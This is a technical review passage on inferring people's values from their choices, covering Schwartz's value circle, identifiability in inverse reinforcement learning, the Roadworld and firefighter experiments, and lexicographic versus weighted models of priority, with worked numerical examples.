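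*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* (2018) provides some evidence about single acts. It collected ratings of "value states", meaning how important values were at a given moment, for 13,873 everyday acts by 374 people. The ratings reproduced the circle for acts that people had chosen freely, but not for other acts. This suggests that people tend to serve compatible values together when they can choose what to do. They may still sometimes serve opposed values together, because the circle is a pattern across thousands of acts and could appear despite a fair number of exceptions.

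### Opposition as a matter of degree

In Schwartz's own account, the further apart two values are on the circle, the more antagonistic their motivations. His diagram places tradition outside conformity in the same wedge because tradition conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, which applies the theory across countries, says that behaviour expressing one value is likely to block the expression of opposed values. If opposition is a matter of probability, one could measure it by how often two values conflict across the situations a person meets. Strict opposites would then be the extreme case, always in conflict, and the surgeon's operation would be an ordinary exception. A fuller measure would also include how much of one value people have to give up for the other.

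*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) describes software that helps engineers spot disagreements early when they design systems that monitor people, such as robots that must keep track of workers. The software scores the conflict between two values by taking their distance on Schwartz's two-dimensional map of 56 specific values and rescaling it to run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (maximum conflict).

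In one example, a factory wants to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker objects because he values freedom, a manager supports the plan because he values authority, and the product owner wants to protect workers' health. Freedom and authority score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of all possible scores, while authority and protection score about 0.27. The conflicts here are between people, but the score depends only on the two values, so it would be the same for a single foreman who cared about both freedom and authority.

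For the same reason, the score cannot reflect a change in the situation. The worker doesn't want the system to identify him. A tracker that recorded positions without names would meet his objection and still let the system warn anyone who came too close to a robot, but the manager could no longer find out who was responsible for an accident. Freedom and authority score 0.55 whether or not the tracker records names.

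Distance also distinguishes poorly between opposed and unrelated values. If ten values are evenly spaced around a circle and distance is scaled so that opposite values score 1, two values separated by an angle *θ* score sin(*θ*/2). Neighbours, 36 degrees apart, score 0.31. Values at right angles would score 0.71, although on Schwartz's theory they are largely independent. The cosine of the angle would separate the cases better, giving 0.81 for neighbours, 0 for values at right angles and −1 for opposites.

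Pfister and colleagues call their score a naïve baseline for deciding what people should discuss first, and warn that a low score is not evidence that conflict is absent. They also lacked the data behind Schwartz's map, so the distances are imprecise.

### Correlation among the available options

Two values can seem opposed because of what happens to be on offer. Chhogyal and colleagues mention a choice between a hotel close to the local attractions and a cheaper one that requires more travel. Suppose that two cities have four hotels each, with scores from 1 to 4 for convenience and for cheapness:

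| | City A: convenience | City A: cheapness | City B: convenience | City B: cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hotel 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hotel 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hotel 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between convenience and cheapness is −0.8 in city A and 0.8 in city B. A traveller with the same priorities in both cities must trade convenience against price in city A, but in city B takes hotel 1, which is both the most convenient and the cheapest.

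Correlation across all the options is also different from conflict in a particular choice. Suppose only hotels 2 and 3 have rooms left. The traveller in city A has no conflict, because hotel 2 is better on both values. The traveller in city B has a conflict, even though the two values are positively correlated across all the hotels in her city.

Society can arrange people's options in a similar way. Schwartz gives the example of a woman in a society with common gender stereotypes, who is likely to be rewarded for pursuing benevolence and penalized for pursuing power. A man in the same job might not be penalized for seeking authority. An observer who saw many such women choose caring work over leadership could easily underestimate how much they valued power. Similarly, parents of young children who give up risky hobbies may like excitement as much as they ever did.

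### Values held for the sake of other values

Sometimes a person holds one value because it serves another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. The paper uses the word "value" for any outcome that someone cares about, including concrete ones like these. Abstract values can depend on each other in the same way. For example, a person may want power mainly because she thinks it will keep her safe.

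On his account the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth to the person in itself, plus whatever it inherits from its expected effects on other outcomes. If an outcome *o* affects only one other outcome *x*, his formula simplifies to:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* given *o*) − *P*(*x* given not *o*)]

Here *r*(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, so vaccination inherits a value of (−100) × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If she slightly dislikes the injection, with an intrinsic value of −2, the total is 4. If she learns that she is already immune, the inherited value falls to zero and the total becomes −2.

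Derivation differs from shared motivation because a derived value is held as a means to another. Miriam values vaccination for the sake of her health, so if a new belief changed her mind about vaccination, she could stop valuing it overnight and still care just as much about her health. Tradition and conformity share a motivation, but neither is simply a means to the other, so losing one wouldn't remove the reason for the other. Two derived values can conflict in a given situation even when they serve the same end. For example, someone recovering from an illness might value both rest and exercise for the sake of her health but have only one free hour.

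An ordinary utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person prefers it, can show that Miriam values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. As de Font-Reaulx points out, a program that used inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her getting the injection that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A linear model with a separate weight for each could also count the same benefit twice, since the 6 points for vaccination come entirely from the expected reduction in flu.

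An observer who knows how values derive from each other can infer values that they have never seen anyone act on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Inferring an underlying value from a derived one is less secure. De Font-Reaulx suggests that someone who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, but she may have got the shot because her employer required it, or to protect a grandmother she visits every week.

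## Why choices leave related values undetermined

Miriam's choice to get a flu shot is compatible with several accounts of what she cares about, and the same is true of most choices. Under the linear model, an observer can calculate exactly how much a given choice leaves undetermined about the agent's values.

### What one choice reveals

Suppose an agent chooses option A over option B. Call A's advantage on the first value *d*₁ and its advantage on the second value *d*₂, with a negative number for a disadvantage. If the agent's weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the choice shows only that

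*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ ≥ 0

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), which uses the linear model to teach robots what people want, relies on the same fact. The sign of the weighted sum determines which option the person prefers, so an answer that only names the preferred option doesn't reveal the size of the sum.

If A is better on both values, the inequality holds for any positive weights. The traveller in city B who books the hotel that is both the most convenient and the cheapest gives an observer no information about her priorities. Values with a shared motivation tend to produce choices like this one, so an observer could watch many of them and learn very little about the values' relative weights.

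If the values conflict, the choice bounds the ratio of their weights. The driver chose the highway, which was 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so efficiency counts for at most 8/3 times as much as sustainability to her. If on another journey the highway is again 0.3 worse on efficiency but only 0.4 better on sustainability, and she drives through the city, then efficiency counts for at least 4/3 times as much. Together, the two choices show that the ratio, which is actually 2, lies between 4/3 and 8/3.

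Another choice narrows that range only if its rate of exchange falls inside it. If a third highway saved 0.9 on fuel, she would take it at any ratio up to 3, and the observer already knows that her ratio is below 3. If she only ever makes the first two journeys, the observer cannot narrow her ratio beyond the range 1.33 to 2.67, however long they watch.

### Values that rise and fall together

A weight is identifiable if the available evidence could in principle pin it down. Suppose that two values always change in a fixed proportion *k*, so that *d*₂ = *kd*₁ for every pair of options. The weighted sum becomes

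*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*kd*₁ = (*w*₁ + *kw*₂)*d*₁

Only *w*₁ + *kw*₂ affects the agent's choices, so only this sum is identifiable. If *k* is 0.5, the weights (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 4) all give a sum of 3. As long as the two values stay in that proportion, an agent who cares only about the first and one who cares mainly about the second will make the same choices, including how much of both values to give up for a third.

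If each option is plotted by its scores on the two values, a fixed proportion between those scores puts all the points on a straight line. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove a related result about learning groundings. If an observer knows how strongly an expert prefers one route to another, and the score depends linearly on two features, comparisons among three routes can be enough to recover the score exactly, provided the routes do not fall on a line when plotted by those features. They add that in practice a learner needs many more comparisons, because nobody knows in advance which ones to choose.

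*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. One is harmless, such as the free choice of scale for the weights. The other comes from the environment, and an observer can remove it by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The fixed proportion between time and fuel is of the second kind, because it might not hold in a town with different roads.

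### Torn or nearly indifferent

The proportion can also be negative. If every gain on one value brings an equal loss on the other, *k* is −1 and only the difference between the weights is identifiable. An agent who cares a lot about both values can then make the same choices as one who cares little about either.

To see this in behaviour, we need a model in which people sometimes choose the option they like less. A common one gives the probability of accepting an offer as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*D*)), where *D* is the weighted difference between accepting and refusing. The person accepts half the time when *D* is 0, and more often as *D* increases.

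Suppose two women are considering job offers that would change their freedom and security. Nadia gives freedom a weight of 5 and security a weight of 4, and she agonises over every offer. Ruth gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and she doesn't much mind what she does.

| Change in freedom and security | *D* for Nadia | Nadia accepts | *D* for Ruth | Ruth accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
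| +1 and −0.5 | 3 | 95% | 1.25 | 78% |
| +1 and −2 | −3 | 5% | 0.5 | 62% |
| +1 and +1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 2 | 88% |

Agents with either pair of weights behave identically in one-for-one trade-offs, however many offers they receive. They behave differently when an offer puts half as much security at stake, and the difference is larger when it puts twice as much at stake. Schwartz's correction for a person's average would also hide the difference, since it turns both pairs of weights into +0.5 and −0.5.

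The last row qualifies the earlier point about options that are better on both values. Such choices reveal nothing about an agent who always picks the best option, but they reveal something about one who chooses with some randomness. About one time in eight, Ruth turns down a job that is better on both values, while Nadia almost never does.

All this assumes that the observer knows how random the two women's choices are. Doubling both someone's weights and the randomness in her choices leaves every probability in the table unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know the randomness can recover only the ratio of the weights. That ratio is still enough to tell Nadia and Ruth apart, as long as the offers vary.

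### The Roadworld experiment

Real values are seldom exactly proportional to each other, but even a rough proportion can mislead an observer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on Roadworld, their Shanghai network of 714 road segments, where a simulated driver chooses the next segment at each intersection. The driver has three values. Sustainability again depends on fuel, efficiency again depends on travel time, and comfort is worse on fast roads. How well a segment serves each value depends on its length and the type of road.

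The experiment used simulated drivers with ten different sets of weights, each of whom always took the best route by those weights. The algorithm started from an initial guess at the weights, predicted how often the driver would use each segment, compared this with the driver's actual use and adjusted the guess. The results were averaged over ten runs for each driver. Neither a shortage of data nor errors in the groundings can explain the algorithm's errors, because it had each driver's complete plan for every starting point and had already learned the groundings almost perfectly.

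The table gives five of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the recovered weights correctly predicted which of two randomly chosen routes the driver would prefer.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Sustainability plus efficiency: true, recovered | Random comparisons predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 0.67, 0.60 | 95.0% |
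| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 0.33, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 0.67, 0.68 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 1.00, 0.98 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 0.67, 0.65 | 98.3% |

In all ten cases, the recovered weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. Yet the algorithm gave sustainability about 15% of the total weight for the driver in the top row, who doesn't care about fuel at all. It also underestimated her weight on efficiency by a third.

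Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues blame the positive correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Fuel consumption tends to be lower on faster roads, so a route that saves time often saves fuel too, and the algorithm can offset a change in one weight with a change in the other. The sums in the third column support this explanation. The algorithm recovered the combined weight of the two values to within 0.03 in nine of the ten cases. Where it got the separate weights wrong, it recovered their sum much more accurately. This is roughly what we would expect if only a sum were identifiable.

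Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. Across the six types of road, the correlation between fuel and time per unit of length is only about 0.3, though total fuel and total time both grow with length, which makes them more closely correlated. It must also matter that the drivers always took their best route. A network contains a limited number of routes, so a range of weights will pick out the same ones, as with the driver who makes only two journeys. The algorithm adjusts its weights only while its predictions are wrong, so it stops at the first weights that reproduce the routes, and these depend partly on where it started. The good result for the driver with equal weights may therefore be partly luck, if the random starting points happened to surround the right answer.

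Two drivers can weigh their values very differently and still have almost the same average scores. Over 1,000 sample journeys, the driver who ignores fuel and the driver who weighs all three values equally both averaged −6.80 for sustainability, −8.99 for comfort and −4.82 for efficiency.

### Why the firefighters were easier

The same algorithm did far better in a simulated high-rise fire. The firefighter agent has two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible). It acts in 1,200 possible situations, which vary in features such as the intensity of the fire and the number of people inside. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried six sets of weights. Even with slightly imperfect groundings, the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002, and the results predicted over 99% of random comparisons.

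Professionalism and proximity trade off at many rates, depending on the action. Finding out more about the building when little is known scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Containing the fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 for proximity, but its score for professionalism drops by 0.2 with each step in the fire's intensity. An observer can therefore use different choices to set different bounds on the ratio of the two weights.

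But the two experiments also differ in how the agents chose. The firefighters chose with some randomness, of exactly the kind the algorithm assumes, so the frequency of each action showed how large the weighted differences were. The drivers always took the best route, so their choices showed only which route that was. To find out how much of the contrast is due to correlation, someone would have to rerun Roadworld with drivers who sometimes take the second-best route.

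### When the correlation breaks

An observer with the wrong weights can still predict routes on the same roads in the same cars, but those predictions may fail when the link between the values changes. For example, electric cars use little energy in slow traffic and a lot at high speed, so the quickest route could become the one that uses the most energy.

Suppose a slow route now scores 2 points better than a fast one on sustainability, 1 point worse on efficiency and the same on comfort. For the driver who weights all three equally, taking the slow route gains 0.67 on sustainability and loses 0.33 on efficiency, so she takes it. The driver who ignores sustainability stays on the fast route. The two drivers would now choose differently, even though their journeys had looked almost the same for years.

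The weights the algorithm recovered for the driver who ignores fuel still give the right answer here, because 2 × 0.148 is less than 0.447. If the slow route were 4 points better on sustainability, the weights would wrongly predict that she takes it. The 95.0% figure doesn't reflect this error because the random comparisons came from the old network, where the correlation still held. A city that used these weights to forecast how many drivers would accept slower roads to help the environment could be badly wrong, even if the weights had predicted traffic perfectly until then.

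### Preferences and irrationality

So far the observer has known how the agent gets from its values to its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward, which covers everything she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward. The proof takes one line, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. A woman who takes the highway every day could want to drive through the city but always fail to act on that want.

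The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
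- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which the reward and the planner are both reversed. So preferring simpler explanations can't even settle whether someone likes or dislikes what she pursues.

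They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay, and an account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is short. Whether or not the conjecture is true, the mirror-image explanation is enough to keep simplicity from singling out the sensible one.

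People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs, not learned from observing behaviour, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, nobody seriously believes that commuters love traffic jams and are perfectly irrational.

Value conflict makes these assumptions harder to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but each is paired with a sensible way of thinking, so the opposite reward is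 no longer an absurd explanation. An observer could look inside Alice's reasoning to see which method she used, but would first have to know what her thoughts refer to.

When an agent has two opposed values, almost anything it does will serve one of them, so an observer can always describe the same act as a priority or as a lapse. This ambiguity doesn't arise for an agent with a single value, because any act against that value must be a mistake of some kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies a case with opposed values. A woman sets off for a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop she passes on the way. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have acted erratically.

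Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, \$100 today is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, which is worth \$55 now. But \$110 in 31 days is worth more now than \$100 in 30 days (\$3.44 versus \$3.23). Someone who discounts this way can sincerely prefer the café until the donuts are close by.

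In another example, the same agent chose the donut shop two times out of three. A program that included hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A program without it inferred that she preferred the donut shop and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depends on the first program's starting assumptions, and rises if they make very erratic behaviour less likely.

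Evans and colleagues then ran an experiment with 120 people in two groups. One group saw the walk that ended in donuts and rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. The other saw a longer walk that avoided the donut shop and rated avoiding temptation highest. Participants in both groups had already seen the woman make two trips that suggested she preferred the café. With that caveat, the ratings support the idea of shared assumptions, but they don't show that the assumptions are correct. Calling the donuts a lapse assumes that her concern for health, and not her taste for sugar, reflects her real values. Someone who thinks people should enjoy themselves more could make the opposite assumption about the same walk.

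Later work has measured the ambiguity that remains once an observer adopts some model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly how far a person can depart from each standard model before an observer draws false conclusions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of ambiguity to agents like the woman in the donut shop. These results help an observer see what errors a wrong model would cause, but the observer still needs some other reason for choosing a model.

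### Questions that pull values apart

An observer who can ask questions can seek out informative choices instead of waiting for them to turn up. In active preference learning, a program keeps a probability for each possible set of weights, picks the comparison whose answer is expected to be most informative about the weights, and updates the probabilities after each answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes the aim as finding the true weights with as few questions as practical.

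How much an observer learns about someone's values depends on which trade it offers. Suppose an observer has met either Nadia or Ruth and thinks the two equally likely. One bit of information would settle which of them it has met. Offering her one unit of freedom in exchange for one unit of security yields 0 bits, because both women would answer in the same way. Offering the unit of freedom for half a unit of security yields about 0.05 bits on average. Offering it for two units of security yields about 0.30 bits, six times as much, because Nadia would nearly always refuse and Ruth would usually accept.

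In both tasks tested in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), a program learned more from questions chosen in this way than from the same number of random questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) presents a method for targeting questions at the parts of a reward that remain unspecified. The method also allows for people attending to only some features when they compare two options, whereas standard models assume that they pick the option with the higher reward.

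The obvious question to ask the Shanghai drivers is whether they would take a slower route that used much less fuel and was equally comfortable. A choice between routes that differed only in fuel would be less useful. It could reveal which drivers don't care about fuel, because they would have no preference, but not how much time the others would give up to save fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect future work to need active learning, but they have not yet tried it on these drivers.

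If fuel and time are closely correlated across routes in the real network, though, the observer will have to describe an imaginary route. The driver's answer is then hypothetical and has no consequences for the driver, which is the usual complaint about questionnaires.

Comparisons also have formal limits. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines the standard assumption that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. If the stretches are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally and leaves the person's answers the same. But it can change the best plan. For example, adding enough reward to every minute on the road would make it best for a driver never to arrive. Comparisons between single steps also give no information about how the person discounts the future, which an observer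 would need to know to distinguish temptation from preference.

A person's answers to questions about her values are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. Better questions can help distinguish how much she cares about fuel from how much she cares about time, but her answers can't establish whether she understands her own priorities.

### The value circle as prior knowledge

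An observer can also use knowledge about people in general. For example, a surgeon's long hours might serve achievement and benevolence in a fixed proportion, so that her work reveals only their combined weight. If she is also fighting hard to run the hospital, she probably cares about power. Achievement is next to power on Schwartz's circle of values, and benevolence is much further away, so the observer might attribute more of her dedication to achievement.

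This inference relies on what other people are like. It could be wrong about her, and further operations wouldn't correct it, because every split of the combined weight predicts the same operations. When choices can't distinguish between two explanations, they don't change the observer's opinion about which is more likely.

Yeste and Rosso tested whether the circle helps with the related task of detecting values in text. They used about 74,000 sentences that annotators had labelled with the nineteen values of Schwartz's later theory. A language model estimated how likely each sentence was to express each value. They then added the circle in two ways. As controls, they used a circle with the values in random order and a network based on how often values occurred together in the training sentences.

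Adding the circle during training made no clear difference. One version penalised the model for assigning probability to values far from the correct ones. This reduced the average distance of its errors from 0.134 to 0.131, but using the random circle reduced it further, to 0.127. Another version gave partial credit for nearby values, and the model's accuracy collapsed.

The circle did better when they applied it afterwards, to the model's finished estimates. Their program chose a set of values for each sentence by starting from those estimates, adding a small bonus for neighbouring values and subtracting a larger penalty for opposed ones. In one sentence about dominance, for example, it removed two mistaken labels from the opposite side of the circle. They scored the results by how badly the errors fitted the circle, with lower scores being better:

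| Structure applied afterwards | Misfit with the circle | Accuracy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5634 | 0.2934 |
| Random circle | 0.5625 | 0.2935 |
| Values that occur together | 0.5628 | 0.2935 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.5480 | 0.2943 |

The true circle produced less misfit than both controls in all five runs, but it had a built-in advantage, because the measure of misfit is based on Schwartz's circle and Yeste and Rosso tuned the program to reduce it. The true circle made the program's mistakes more orderly but hardly changed its accuracy, which matters more to an observer. The test may have been a hard one for the circle, because most of the sentences that expressed any value expressed only one, which left few pairs of values to which the circle could apply.

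Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that a badly specified circle could suppress genuine value conflict. The risk is greatest for people like Nadia, who put two opposed values well above the rest. Suppose an observer concludes from the circle that such people are rare, and so starts with odds of four to one that the woman he is observing is Ruth rather than Nadia. If he sees her respond only to one-for-one offers, his odds will still be four to one after a thousand offers.

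## Weights and rankings as models of a value system

The Shanghai drivers' values were hard to infer even though the researchers had programmed the drivers to add up weighted scores. A real person may settle conflicts in some other way, in which case no set of weights is correct. The main alternative is a ranking, in which the more important value always takes priority. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* examined 57 articles about software that reasons with values and found that they used partial or complete rankings, and only occasionally numerical weights. Researchers who learn values from behaviour tend to use weights.

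### What weights cannot express

If an agent's values are weighted, a large enough gain on one value can always compensate for a loss on another. Within the limits described above, the ratio of the weights can be inferred from which trades the agent accepts as the amount gained on one value per unit lost on the other varies.

A weighted sum can count the same motive twice when values on the observer's list overlap. Suppose a woman cares equally about security and stimulation, and a job abroad would score 1 on stimulation and −0.6 on security. With weights of 1/2 each, the total is 0.2, so she takes the job. Now suppose the observer lists "safety" and "stability" instead of security. For her these are two names for the same concern, so the job scores −0.6 on both. Equal weights now give security two thirds of the total weight, and the job scores (1 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3, or about −0.07, so the observer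 wrongly predicts that she will turn it down.

Fitting the weights to her choices would correct the prediction, but the weights could still be misleading. The fit might give safety and stability 1/4 each and stimulation 1/2, which would make stimulation look twice as important as safety or stability.

Established lists have the same problem. Equal weights on Schwartz's ten values put 20% of the total on self-transcendence and 20% on self-enhancement. With his nineteen values, those shares become 26% and 16%, because he divided universalism into three values and power into only two. Equal weights are a natural first guess for an observer with little data.

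Weights can also fail to capture a preference for balance. Suppose a man scores three holidays on security and novelty. His usual resort scores (1, 0), backpacking in an unfamiliar country scores (0, 1), and a guided tour of that country scores (0.45, 0.45). He books the tour because he wants some of each. If security has weight *w* and novelty has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. At least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights ranks the tour first.

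An observer who uses weights must therefore treat the tour as a mistake. Under the usual model of noisy choice, non-negative weights can give the tour a probability of at most one third, and they reach that maximum only when both weights are zero. So if he books the tour every year for twenty years, the best-fitting weights imply that he cares about neither value and chooses at random.

This result depends partly on how the observer scores the options. If he replaces each score with its square root, 0.45 becomes 0.67 and the tour scores highest with equal weights. Taking the square root gives diminishing returns, so the first bit of novelty counts for more than the last. Adding up values can therefore represent an agent who wants some of each, but the observer has to know how quickly the returns diminish. He can't learn this by asking which of two holidays is more novel, because the answer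 is the same on either scale.

### The independence condition

Rescaling can't rescue every case. Additive weights require that a preference between two options does not depend on what the options have in common. Suppose that X and Y have the same score *c* on a third value. The agent prefers X if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*c* > *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + *w*₃*c*

The term *w*₃*c* cancels, so changing *c* for both options cannot reverse the preference. The same is true if each score is replaced by its square root or any other function of it.

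Values with a shared motivation can easily violate this condition. Power and achievement, for example, both bring esteem. Suppose a surgeon judges a job by doubling its score on power or achievement, whichever is higher, and adding its score on stimulation. She is offered job X, which would give her authority but bore her, and job Y, which would excite her but give her no authority.

| | Job X | Job Y |
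|---|---|---|
| Both at an obscure clinic (achievement 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Both at a famous hospital (achievement 1) | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 |

She takes job X at the clinic, where authority is her only source of esteem, but job Y at the famous hospital, where her work earns her esteem anyway. Her preference reverses even though the two jobs never differ in achievement. Her choice at the clinic implies that power outweighs stimulation, and her choice at the hospital implies the opposite, so no single set of weights fits both choices.

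Weights can still describe an agent well when her values share a motivation. Suppose she seeks both power and achievement for the esteem they bring. If she could never have enough esteem, each value would add its full amount. Weights describe her less well when satisfying one value leaves less for the other to add. Some models, such as the Choquet integral, drop the condition that values contribute independently and give combinations of values their own weights.

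### Strict priority

Under strict priority, an agent compares options on its most important value and moves to the next value only if the options tie. No gain on a lower value can make up for any loss on a higher one.

Strict priority avoids double counting, because if safety and stability are the same value, options that tie on one also tie on the other. But it can't explain the holiday, since putting security first selects the resort and putting novelty first selects backpacking. It can't explain the surgeon's choices either. The two jobs always tie on achievement, so her choice should depend only on whether she ranks power or stimulation higher, and should be the same in both places.

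Ordinary choices may not show whether an agent gives one value strict priority over another or just a very large weight. If any two options' scores on the top value are either equal or at least 0.1 apart, and scores on the other value run from 0 to 1, then weighting the top value more than 10 times as heavily as the other produces the same choices as strict priority.

When both scores can take any value on a continuous scale, no single reward function can represent strict priority. For each score *x* on the top value, the reward of (*x*, 1) would have to exceed the reward of (*x*, 0), leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of *x* could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more possible scores than fractions, so no such reward function can exist.

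To learn a priority order, an observer needs to see ties, because a lower-ranked value affects a choice only when the options tie on every value above it. If two options tie on any given value 20% of the time, independently of the others, the second value matters in 20% of choices, the third in 4% and the fourth in 0.8%. An observer could quickly learn the top two of someone's ten values from her choices and still not know the order of the other eight for years.

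### Inferring priorities from choices

Real options seldom tie exactly, so a practical method has to treat small differences as ties. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give each value a threshold *ε* that a difference must exceed to count as significant. If *d* is option A's advantage on a value, the probability that the agent regards A as significantly better on it is

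1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*d* − *ε*)))

where a higher *α* means less randomness. With two values, the probability of preferring A is the probability that A is significantly better on the first, plus the probability that neither is significantly better on the first times the probability that A is significantly better on the second. The method learns the ranked rewards and the thresholds together from observed comparisons. Earlier methods needed a list of the relevant attributes and learned only their order.

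One study fitted a weighted model and a ranked model to the allocation of donated livers in the United States in 2019, using about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who was matched with a liver and one who could have been. Need depends on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit is the number of extra days a transplant would give. In the weighted model, which combined both into a single reward, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so about 104 extra days of benefit would offset a 65-day difference in need. The ranked model put need first, and when two patients' need differed by more than about 65 days, almost no benefit could compensate.

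The ranked model fits what is known about how livers are allocated in the United States. Hospitals receive offers according to how sick their patients are, and clinicians may then decline an offer and wait for a liver that would help their patient more. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real priority, but the "agent" here is a set of rules applied by many people, so it doesn't show that individuals rank their own values in this way.

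Thresholds can make preferences circular, as Hüyük and colleagues also point out. For example, a clinician who ignores differences in need of up to 65 days and goes by benefit instead could prefer patient A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Patient | Days of life without a transplant | Extra days with one |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 900 |
| Q | 60 | 600 |
| R | 20 | 300 |

She prefers patient P to Q and Q to R, because the patients in each pair differ in need by only 40 days. But she prefers R to P, because they differ by 80 days. Her preferences are circular, so they don't give a ranking of the patients even though her values have a clear ranking.

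A ceiling on the top-ranked value is more useful. In a simulated cancer treatment, Hüyük and colleagues had clinicians first keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or above, with no credit for exceeding 5, and then shrink the tumour as much as possible. A ceiling also explains why the man chooses the guided tour. If he treats any security score above 0.4 as good enough, the resort and the tour tie on security, and the tour wins on novelty. Some rankings can therefore express a wish for balance that weights on the original scores cannot.

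### Choosing norms by ranked values

A ranking may also turn into weights when someone has to calculate with it. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or forbid an action. In its example, people walking along a path find rubbish in the way. The decision-maker ranks civility above timeliness and can adopt only one of three norms. Each norm has a score between −1 and 1 for how far it promotes each value.

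| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| People must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| People must clean up all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Under strict priority, the duty to clean up everything would win because it does the most for civility. The method instead converts the ranking into numbers and adds up the results, so it selects the duty to clean up rubbish in one's way. The lowest-ranked value gets 1, and every other value gets one more than the sum of the numbers below it. Three ranked values therefore get 4, 2 and 1.

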